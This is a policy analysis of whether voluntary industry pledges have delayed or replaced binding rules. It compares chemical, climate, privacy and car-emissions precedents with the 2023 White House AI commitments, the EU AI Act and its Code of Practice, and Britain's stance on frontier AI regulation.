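In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Western chemical companies expected tougher laws. Canada's chemical trade association started a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing accidents, reducing pollution and planning for emergencies.

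The programme did not stop Congress from legislating. In 1986, before the American association had joined, Congress passed a law that made plants report their toxic releases and help local communities plan for emergencies. In 1990, when the programme was under way, Congress added accident-prevention duties to the Clean Air Act and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

Responsible Care also did little to improve members' conduct in its first decade. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and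 estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

King and Lenox's explanation was the lack of sanctions. In those years the association did not require outside verification and hardly punished members that fell short, so a company with a poor record could join and share in the programme's reputation without changing much. The association later required members to obtain independent certification.

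There is a stronger case that Responsible Care delayed a law after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when senators worried that terrorists might target chemical plants. Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill that would have required plants to assess their weaknesses and consider safer processes. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, opposed the bill and pointed to the security code it had just added to Responsible Care. The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate, and Congress did not authorise federal security rules for chemical plants until 2006.

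The security code left out most of the plants that worried legislators. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found in a 2003 report that the association's members ran only about 1,000 of the roughly 15,000 sites that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The code may still have helped to delay the law, but the bill might have failed even without the code. Companies strongly disliked the idea of regulators influencing their choice of chemical processes, and control of the Senate changed hands after the 2002 elections.

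### German industry's climate declaration

In the early 1990s the European Commission proposed a tax on energy and carbon dioxide, and the German government was preparing an ordinance that would have made companies use their waste heat. In March 1995, just before the first United Nations climate conference opened in Berlin, German industry associations promised to cut their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use by up to 20% between 1987 and 2005. The target applied to emissions per unit of output, so total emissions could rise if production grew.

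In open exchange for the pledge, the government put the waste-heat ordinance on hold and said it would try to exempt participating companies from the tax if Europe adopted it. In 1996 the associations strengthened the pledge by removing the words "up to", moving the starting year to 1990 and accepting a research institute as an independent monitor.

The pledge replaced the ordinance, as both sides said at the time. It had much less influence on the European tax. Britain and some other countries objected to the EU setting any taxes, and by the end of 1994 governments had largely given up on a common tax. Germany introduced its own energy taxes in 1999, after a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won power. The pledge may have helped manufacturers get the greatly reduced rates they paid, although fear of foreign competition would have been a reason for lower rates anyway.

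It is doubtful that the companies did more than they would have done anyway. Böhringer and Frondel studied the cement industry in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments: Monitoring Is Not Enough!* (2002) and questioned whether its pledge had required much effort beyond business as usual. Energy use per tonne of product tends to fall as companies replace old equipment, so a monitor can report steady progress towards a target that the industry would have reached without a pledge. The same problem arises when an AI company promises to carry out safety tests it already runs.

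### Online privacy in the United States

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, surveyed about 1,400 websites. Most of them collected personal information, but only 14% of commercial sites told visitors anything about what they did with it. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one that year. The agency also warned that it might recommend a broader law if the industry did not improve. Companies formed the Online Privacy Alliance, drew up guidelines and supported "seal" programmes, which let websites display a badge if they met certain standards.

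In 1999 the FTC cited progress in self-regulation when it advised Congress that broader online privacy legislation was not yet appropriate. But a year later, after another survey, the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. Although most sites now had some kind of privacy statement, the agency found that only 20% of the sites in its random sample even partly followed all four practices it considered basic: giving notice, offering a choice, letting people see their data, and keeping the data secure.

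Congress did not pass a broad privacy law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the agency's support for one and said it would concentrate on enforcing existing laws. The threat of legislation had faded for several reasons, including a change of president, the collapse of many internet companies and Congress's focus on terrorism after September 2001. Self-regulation probably delayed legislation by a year or so when the pressure was greatest, and the industry was lucky that the pressure then faded.

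Several of the voluntary programmes then shrank or closed. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, World Privacy Forum, 2011) describes a series of groups that the industry created when regulation seemed likely and neglected or closed when it no longer did. One of these, formed by companies that sold personal records, started in 1997 and shut down in 2001. The Network Advertising Initiative, which the FTC had endorsed in 2000, shrank to a few members. We would expect this pattern if the companies had promised only as much as the threat of law required.

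### The European carmakers' agreement

In the mid-1990s, EU environment ministers wanted new cars to emit an average of no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The average was then about 186 grams. In July 1998 the carmakers' association, ACEA, offered to reach 140 grams by 2008. The Commission accepted, and made clear that it would propose a law if the industry fell short.

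Progress was good at first and then slowed. The target applied to the association as a whole, so each company could hope that others would make the cuts while it kept selling heavier and more powerful cars. By 2007 the Commission had seen that the industry would miss the target, and it announced a law that year. In 2008 the average new car sold in the EU still emitted about 154 grams. The law passed in 2009, with a limit of 130 grams by 2015, a separate target for each manufacturer, and fines. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early.

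The agreement delayed binding rules by about ten years, and the eventual law was weaker than the ministers' original aim. It's less clear that a law would have passed in 1998 without the agreement, since countries with large car industries, especially Germany, resisted strict limits before and after it. The agreement also made the later law easier to pass. It set the companies an emissions target and a deadline, and the EU had set up official monitoring of new cars' emissions, so it was hard to argue that voluntary action had worked.

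Monitoring had limits even under the binding law. The official figures came from laboratory tests, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and about 40% more by 2015. Part of the improvement in the official figures therefore did not occur on the road.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

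Like the car industry, AI has few companies that matter, and most of the best-known ones signed the Seoul commitments. According to Malhotra and colleagues, a modest pledge is most effective against strict rules when sign-up is this broad. A small group can also coordinate more easily, though each carmaker still had a reason to leave the work to the others. The Seoul commitments avoid part of that problem because every company has to publish its own framework. But each company also chooses its own thresholds, so there is no common figure, like the carmakers' 140 grams, that would show that the industry as a whole had failed.

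Outsiders can see much less of what companies do in AI than in these other industries. The FTC could check whether a website had a privacy statement by visiting it, and laboratories can measure a car's emissions, though imperfectly. King and Lenox could find fault with Responsible Care only because the 1986 law had forced chemical plants to report their toxic releases. The White House and Seoul pledges created no comparable public record. An outsider can read a published framework but usually can't tell how hard the company looked for a dangerous capability or what it did with the results. A weak AI pledge could therefore remain credible for longer than the carmakers' agreement did. But if the Swiss results carry over, a pledge that nobody can check may be less convincing from the start.

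A modest reporting requirement could make voluntary promises much easier to judge, and there is some evidence that the public would accept one. NRP 73 (2021), a Swiss research programme on sustainable economies, reports that citizens were willing to give governments strong powers over voluntary schemes, including public reporting and early triggers for regulation. The carmakers' agreement had rough versions of both, through official monitoring and the Commission's threat to legislate.

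The comparison is weakest on the harm caused by waiting. Europe lost about a decade of lower car emissions, but the government could still pass a law once it knew that the agreement had failed. The most severe risks in AI companies' frameworks, such as help with biological weapons, could cause enormous harm before anyone discovered that a promise was inadequate. A disaster would probably lead to legislation quickly, as Bhopal did, but too late for the people the promise was supposed to protect.

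## Did the 2023 White House pledges slow legislation in Congress?

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive asked senators for a law on frontier AI. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments two months later. Congress had still not passed such a law by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had partly taken its place. Whether the pledges contributed to the lack of a law depends on how close Congress was to passing one before the companies signed, and on what senators did with the pledges afterwards.

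### How close was a law in mid-2023?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to managing the risks of powerful AI. He proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (PBS News, 2023). He also suggested testing requirements for companies to meet before releasing a model, as DW reported in *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

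According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who backed a federal AI agency at the hearing included the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Companies seem to have taken the prospect seriously too. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) reported that most of them had accepted some regulation as inevitable and were approaching lawmakers early to get their ideas heard.

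But a licensing law would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats and their allies held 51 seats, and a majority in the House, which Republicans controlled. The industry was also divided. IBM's witness at the May hearing preferred rules for particular uses of AI. By July, some smaller competitors worried that the cost of complying with regulation would drive them out and leave the market to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to an Associated Press report on the pledges published by PBS.

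A month before the companies signed the pledges, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, had already decided to hold months of briefings before drafting a bill. On 21 June 2023 he presented his SAFE Innovation framework, a list of goals for AI legislation, and announced a series of forums where experts would brief senators in the autumn.

### What policymakers said the pledges were for

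The Washington Times (2023) reported that on the day of the signing, Biden promised more executive action "in the weeks ahead". The Associated Press described the commitments as an immediate measure before a longer push for laws.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, gave a similar account three years later. The journalist Sanger (2026) quotes him as saying that officials recognised in 2023 that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and that Biden followed up with an executive order for that reason. Buchanan has an interest in defending his own work, and he has since consulted for Anthropic. Still, the administration said on the day of the signing that it was drafting an order, so he did not invent the plan in hindsight. His account explains the order better than the lack of a statute, and the administration never put a frontier AI bill of its own before Congress.

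Nearly all the senators who commented on the pledges said they were not enough. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*, Schumer praised Biden for securing the pledges but said that legislation was needed to build on them. Ed Markey and Amy Klobuchar told Congress to act, Axios reported, and Angus King welcomed the promise to watermark AI-generated content but wanted more. Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, called for "some degree of regulation" in *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023).

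Senator Richard Blumenthal used the pledges to argue for a law. In his opening remarks at a hearing four days after the signing, he called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office. He then listed the rules he wanted, including testing by outsiders and licences for high-risk development, and said that the companies' commitments on testing and transparency showed that "these goals are achievable" and would not stifle innovation. This resembles Denicolò's model, in which a company's voluntary action persuades a government that a duty is affordable. But Blumenthal drew this conclusion from a promise only days old, before the companies had spent anything on keeping it.

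Warner's position was more mixed. On 16 August he wrote to all seven signatories that Congress was responsible for making laws (Warner, 2023). He asked them "in the interim" to extend the pledges to their less capable models, which the July text left out, and to add promises to consumers, such as measures against fake intimate images and real-time facial recognition. By asking for more promises, he was treating the pledges as a temporary substitute for law, even if he would have preferred a statute. But he had asked AI companies for similar commitments in April, before the White House deal, so the deal did not cause him to switch from legislating to asking for promises.

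None of these senators cited the pledges as a reason to oppose a bill. But the sample is skewed, since all were Democrats except King, an independent who caucuses with them. Opponents of a licensing law were more likely to be Republicans, and many of them didn't need the pledges as an argument because they already believed regulation would slow American companies and help China.

The clearest example of someone using the pledges to argue against binding rules came from outside Congress. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, welcomed the pledges as "soft law" that governments can write and revise faster than statutes. In ITIF's *Starting With Private-Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance* (2023), they urged the administration to press the European Union to follow the American example and avoid "heavy-handed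 regulations" such as its AI Act. Europe was about to pass that law, while Congress had no comparable bill for them to oppose.

### What commentators expected

Lawyers disagreed about whether the pledges would slow legislation in Congress or encourage it. In *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, the law firm Morrison Foerster thought the pledges might guide future regulation towards rules the industry would support and "perhaps forestall regulation", because Congress would be less inclined to hurry if companies were improving by themselves. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, thought in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges could support further formal regulation. Both firms were advising clients on what might happen, and neither had evidence yet.

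People who expected the pledges to hinder legislation mostly cited the history of the internet. Griffin, writing for Mozilla, said that lawmakers had too often deferred to the opinions and interests of technology companies since the early internet laws of the 1990s, though she called the White House pledges a good, small first step. Axios described voluntary promises as a tactic technology companies had long used to head off legislation. In its account, lawmakers propose a bill, companies quickly offer a new promise, and the bill dies.

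One of Axios's examples was the Honest Ads Act, which Klobuchar, Warner and the Republican John McCain introduced in 2017 to extend the disclosure rules for political ads on television and radio to the internet. In 2018 Facebook and Twitter opened public archives of political ads on their own sites, and the bill never became law. But both companies endorsed the bill that year, and the Senate's Republican leaders had their own reasons not to bring it to a vote, since they disliked new campaign finance rules in general. The case fits the pattern Axios describes but doesn't establish that the archives stopped the bill.

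Brandie Nonnecke, who then ran a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, thought critics were comparing the pledges with a law that the United States was unlikely to pass. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, gave three arguments for their value:

- The tests and reports that companies had promised would produce records, which the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence when it policed unfair or deceptive conduct.
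- Voluntary disclosure would avoid lawsuits. A court had struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because it violated the platforms' right to free speech. A law that forced AI companies to open their data and models could meet the same objection.
- Competitors that share information about risks and flaws could make safety research faster.

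Her second argument applies to rules that compel disclosure, so it does not show that Congress would have struggled to require tests or licences. Her first argument depends on the commission choosing to act. But her starting point, that party politics often blocks American technology laws, has held up well. If Congress could not have passed a law anyway, the pledges did not replace one.

David Morar and Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute made a different forecast. They warned in Tech Policy Press that toothless self-regulation would anger members of Congress and might lead to badly designed laws. On this view, a weak pledge makes legislation more likely. Wang and colleagues later found that the signatories' record was very uneven, but Congress did not pass a frontier AI law in response.

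### The licensing proposal and Schumer's forums

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed high-risk AI or models as sophisticated as GPT-4. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) explains that applicants would have to test models for potential harm before deploying them and disclose problems that came up after launch. Several of these requirements overlapped with the July pledges, but a company that failed to meet the requirements could lose the right to develop its models.

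Microsoft, one of the original signatories, supported the proposal. Its president, Brad Smith, testified on 12 September that licensing was "indispensable" in high-risk cases, according to Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023). He suggested combining the framework with safety controls like those in the White House commitments, as IAPP reported in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*. On the day of the July signing, Smith had already said that Microsoft would go beyond the pledge by supporting a licensing regime. We would expect this from a company that saw the pledge as preparation for a law, but also from a large company that could afford a licence more easily than its smaller rivals could.

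At the same hearing, Hawley said Congress had "outsourced" the issue of social media to large corporations, and he called the result an unmitigated disaster, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. So at least one influential Republican saw the failure of earlier self-regulation as a reason to legislate.

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. He and Hawley did not turn the framework into a licensing statute in 2023 or 2024.

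Schumer's first forum took place on 13 September, a day after eight more companies had signed the White House pledges. Senators met executives from the largest AI developers behind closed doors, as Michigan Public reported in *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023). Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had agreed that government needed a role in regulating AI. This general agreement did not settle whether that role should include licences.

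Eight more forums followed before the end of the year. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a report on what they had learned. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence, but left most questions about regulation to Senate committees. They asked the committees to work out when a law should require frontier models to be tested before release. They also encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and hold back those that fell short of industry standards, which is close to what the White House signatories had already promised.

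In July 2024 the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved a group of AI bills. Schumer said many of them were "exactly what I had in mind" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees*). One bill would have given the government's new AI testing institute a permanent basis in law and the task of writing voluntary standards. It expired when the Congress ended in January 2025.

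The Senate had moved from a proposal for compulsory licences to a bill about voluntary standards. The pledges could have weakened the legislation by making a voluntary approach look normal. More likely, the committee wrote a bill that could attract Republican votes, which it would have needed with or without the pledges.

### The executive order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed the executive order that his staff had been drafting since the summer. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model then known had used. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their red-teaming.

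Biden's executive order made part of the pledges compulsory. Developers had to report the results of the safety tests they ran, but they could still release a model that did badly. His administration also set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to write standards and test new models before release. Companies gave the institute access by agreement, so this testing was voluntary.

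Republicans and the industry regarded the compulsory disclosures as an overreach at the time, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order that required them, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. If the requirements had been in a statute, Trump would have needed another act of Congress to repeal them.

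### What would have happened without the pledges?

There is little sign that the pledges replaced a law, since no prominent sponsor dropped a bill and cited them as the reason. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed much stricter rules seven weeks after the first signing. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and they introduced a bill that December with Maggie Hassan. King had welcomed one of the July pledges but evidently still thought a law was necessary.

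Delay is harder to rule out, because a legislator who quietly gives a bill lower priority leaves no record. The pledges did not cause the most visible delay, Schumer's long series of forums, because he had announced the forums a month before the pledges. The pledges may have had a less direct effect through the White House. Biden could cite them in July and his executive order in October as evidence that he was dealing with AI, which made it politically easier for him to leave legislation to Congress. The order probably mattered more, since it was broader and had some legal force. But the administration might have left legislation to Congress anyway, because a law had poor prospects in a Republican House.

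The pledges could have prevented a law only if Congress would otherwise have passed one. If there was a one-in-ten chance in July 2023 that Congress would require frontier developers to be licensed by January 2025, which is a guess, then even if the pledges removed that chance entirely, there was a nine-in-ten chance that Congress would not have passed such a law without them.

Even one in ten may be too high, because Congress has failed to pass technology bills that had far more support than AI licensing ever did. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy law by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill to protect children online by 91 votes to 3, but it died in the House. Congress can pass technology laws, and in April 2024 it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. But that law concerned a foreign adversary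 and did not subject American companies to a new regulator.

More recent events also suggest that the main obstacle is Congress itself. By September 2026 technology executives were again calling for regulation, but the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that the executives had run into "political intransigence" in Washington. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal for federal oversight, was still only a bill in August. This evidence is imperfect because the old pledges had never formally lapsed and companies had made new ones since. Even so, it is hard to blame the July 2023 pledges for Congress's failure to legislate three years later.

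The low odds of a law also bear on why the companies signed. In the worked example, an industry facing a one-in-four chance of a law has no need to promise anything. If the companies knew how unlikely a statute was, preventing one would have been a poor reason to sign. But Axios described them as thinking that some regulation was coming, so they may have signed partly to head off a law, even though none was ever close to passing.

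Fake intimate images offer a rough comparison, because Congress did pass a law on them. In September 2024 the White House announced voluntary commitments from several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to keep their models from producing sexual images of real people without consent. The Senate had a bill, the Take It Down Act, that made it a crime to publish such images and required websites to remove them. Senators passed it that December, and Trump signed a reintroduced version in May 2025. The commitments did not stop the law, but they covered building models, while the law mainly covered publishing images. The law addressed harm to identifiable victims and had sponsors in both parties and the support of several large technology companies. AI licensing also had some support in both parties, but it would have created a new regulator with power over a whole industry,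 and many Republicans would probably have opposed that whatever the companies had promised.

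## Did voluntary codes displace binding rules in Europe and Britain?

The European Union and Britain dealt with the same frontier developers and received many of the same pledges. By December 2026 the EU had a law on the most capable AI models, with fines for breaking it, while the British government had not introduced a bill. In both places a law was more likely than it ever was in Congress. The EU was already negotiating one when the first White House pledges appeared, and Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising one.

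### OpenAI's lobbying on the draft AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but contained almost nothing about general-purpose systems that customers could adapt to many uses. During 2022 the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which must both approve EU laws, debated whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk too.

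*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials in Brussels they were worried that the EU's proposed AI Act would class more systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees said they were doing all they could to reduce the risks, but did not explicitly argue that OpenAI should therefore face lighter rules.

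OpenAI came closer to making this argument in a seven-page paper it sent to officials that September. The company described its safety measures at length, including a ban on generating images of specific people and work on tools to detect AI-generated pictures. It called this approach "industry-leading", then objected to wording that might put all its general-purpose systems in the high-risk category. Perrigo took this to mean that OpenAI thought its own measures should be enough. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate".

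In this case a developer cited its own voluntary practices to support a request for lighter rules, whereas in Washington mostly commentators made that connection. But OpenAI wrote the paper ten months before the White House commitments, so it was citing company policies rather than a public pledge. The paper also argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself and only some of its uses were, an argument that a company with no safety programme could have made.

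The draft then moved in OpenAI's direction. The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It created a separate category for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data, with fewer duties for their developers. Parliament also left out an amendment, opposed by OpenAI, that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI contributed, and harder to know whether its account of its safety work persuaded anyone.

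OpenAI's public position was less consistent. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked American senators to create a licensing agency. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. The company may have sincerely wanted regulation while disliking this law, but its lobbying is a reason to give little weight to its general statements in favour of rules.

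### The proposal for "mandatory self-regulation"

Voluntary codes came closest to replacing part of the AI Act in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed them for foundation models. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Reuters reported in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the three governments opposed statutory rules for these models and wanted the codes for an interim period.

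The phrase is close to a contradiction, since self-regulation is normally voluntary. The governments seem to have meant that developers would have to follow a code, though the paper proposed no sanctions at the start for breaking it (Euractiv, 2023). Developers would also have to produce model cards, documents that describe a model to its users. In passages that TechInformed quoted, the governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI and not from the technology itself.

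Observers attributed much of the pressure for this proposal to the developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had a well-connected advocate in Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser and shareholder. Neither company had signed the White House commitments. They argued mainly that strict duties would hold back European companies trying to catch up with American ones. The most serious European attempt to replace a binding rule with a voluntary code therefore did not depend on anyone's record of keeping voluntary commitments.

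The attempt failed. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to object, and Parliament's negotiators refused to accept a law without binding duties for foundation models. In December, Parliament and the member states agreed on duties for all developers of general-purpose models and heavier duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. France, Germany and Italy then voted for the Act with the other member states.

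The paper may still have weakened the law. Parliament's version had required all developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks, while the final law required this only for models with systemic risk. The threshold for systemic risk probably excluded every model that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released by the time of the deal. But the two-tier system did not originate with the paper, since Spain, which was chairing the talks among governments, had proposed one in October, before the three countries circulated their paper. The paper may have helped to keep the lower tier's requirements light.

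### From pledges to the Code of Practice

While the negotiations continued, the Commission prepared its own voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, which asked companies to start applying parts of the Act before they had to. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, proposed it in May 2023. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed it in September 2024. They promised to draw up a strategy for complying with the Act, identify which of their systems were likely to count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI.

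The Pact could hardly have forestalled the Act, which was already in force when the companies signed. It was a transitional measure, and the companies that joined it knew which legal duties were coming and when, unlike the White House signatories.

The Act also gave a voluntary code a permanent role. On 10 July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), companies can use the code to show that they comply with the law, but it does not replace the law or exempt them from it. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

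The code's safety chapter borrows heavily from earlier pledges. Signatories have to write a safety framework much like those promised in Seoul. They also have to submit the framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. By 2025 several developers had followed such frameworks for more than a year and could not easily claim that the task was impossible, which is good evidence that voluntary pledges can make binding rules easier to introduce.

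Companies could also use the drafting process to weaken their duties. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that developers had attended dedicated workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had far less access. The developers had useful technical knowledge but also an obvious interest in a lenient code.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the European code, while xAI signed only its safety chapter. Mistral signed even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that same month in asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. OpenAI then asked California to accept the code as a substitute for some of the state's own rules.

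Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and published its own safety framework, none of which anyone could enforce, but it rejected a code that regulators would use to judge it. We would expect roughly this from a company that prefers pledges to law, but Meta may have objected mainly to the code's copyright provisions, which the earlier pledges did not contain.

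Meta's refusal to sign the European code mattered less than it would have under a purely voluntary system, where a company that leaves a pledge is free of its promise. The Act still applies to Meta, which lost only one convenient way of meeting its legal duties and has to show in some other way that it complies.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and its recipients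 included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the requests show what regulators expect of developers.

The EU AI Act is not yet a strong constraint. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. If the Commission rarely uses its powers, the European code could differ little in practice from an American pledge.

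In July 2026 an amending law also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Legislators did not trade this delay for a new pledge, which shows that businesses can get binding rules postponed without promising anything. The same law banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

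### Britain under Sunak

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had already chosen not to legislate on AI when the first major pledges were made. In March 2023 it published a policy paper that set out principles for existing regulators to apply to AI in their own fields. Lord Harper, who served in that government, still defended the approach in a June 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

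In October 2023 Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because the government wanted to encourage innovation and could not write sensible laws for a technology it did not yet understand. But he also said that developers should not be left to check their own work. At the Bletchley Park summit a week later, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to do the testing.

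This arrangement was stronger than the White House commitments because a public body with its own experts would examine the models. But it still depended on the companies' consent, since the institute had no legal power to demand a model or to stop a company from releasing one.

In February 2024 the British government said it would consider binding duties for developers of the most capable systems if existing measures no longer seemed adequate. Doubts about whether companies would carry out their voluntary commitments could be one reason. Ministers thus made the success of voluntary measures part of the official test for legislation. The Seoul commitments followed in May, the day before Sunak called a general election.

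### Labour's promised bill

The pledges did not satisfy the Labour opposition. In February 2024 its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, said that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code and make companies share their test results. Labour's manifesto, published three weeks after the Seoul commitments, promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

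After Labour won, it softened the promise. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these companies. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, the government was supposed to have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024 but did not publish one, and a consultation expected in late 2025 had not appeared by spring 2026.

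Kyle, by then technology secretary, had said in November 2024 that he wanted to make the companies' testing agreements legally binding. This would have codified the Bletchley arrangement, but a law based on that pledge could still have been weak. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers had described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about existing systems such as ChatGPT.

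The government postponed the bill in 2025. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that it wanted to align itself with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment in AI. Kyle planned a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the next session of Parliament. The same report cited a survey in which 88% of British people said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks. The public evidently still wanted the government to have such powers despite the voluntary pledges, but this support was not enough to produce a bill.

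### Britain's case for waiting in 2026

By February 2026 ministers were presenting voluntary testing as part of a wider regulatory system. That month Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design, and suggested that Britain had no system of prior approval. The committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records that he named one law on automated decisions. He said most other regulators check compliance after release, while the AI Security Institute works with developers before it, and he called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

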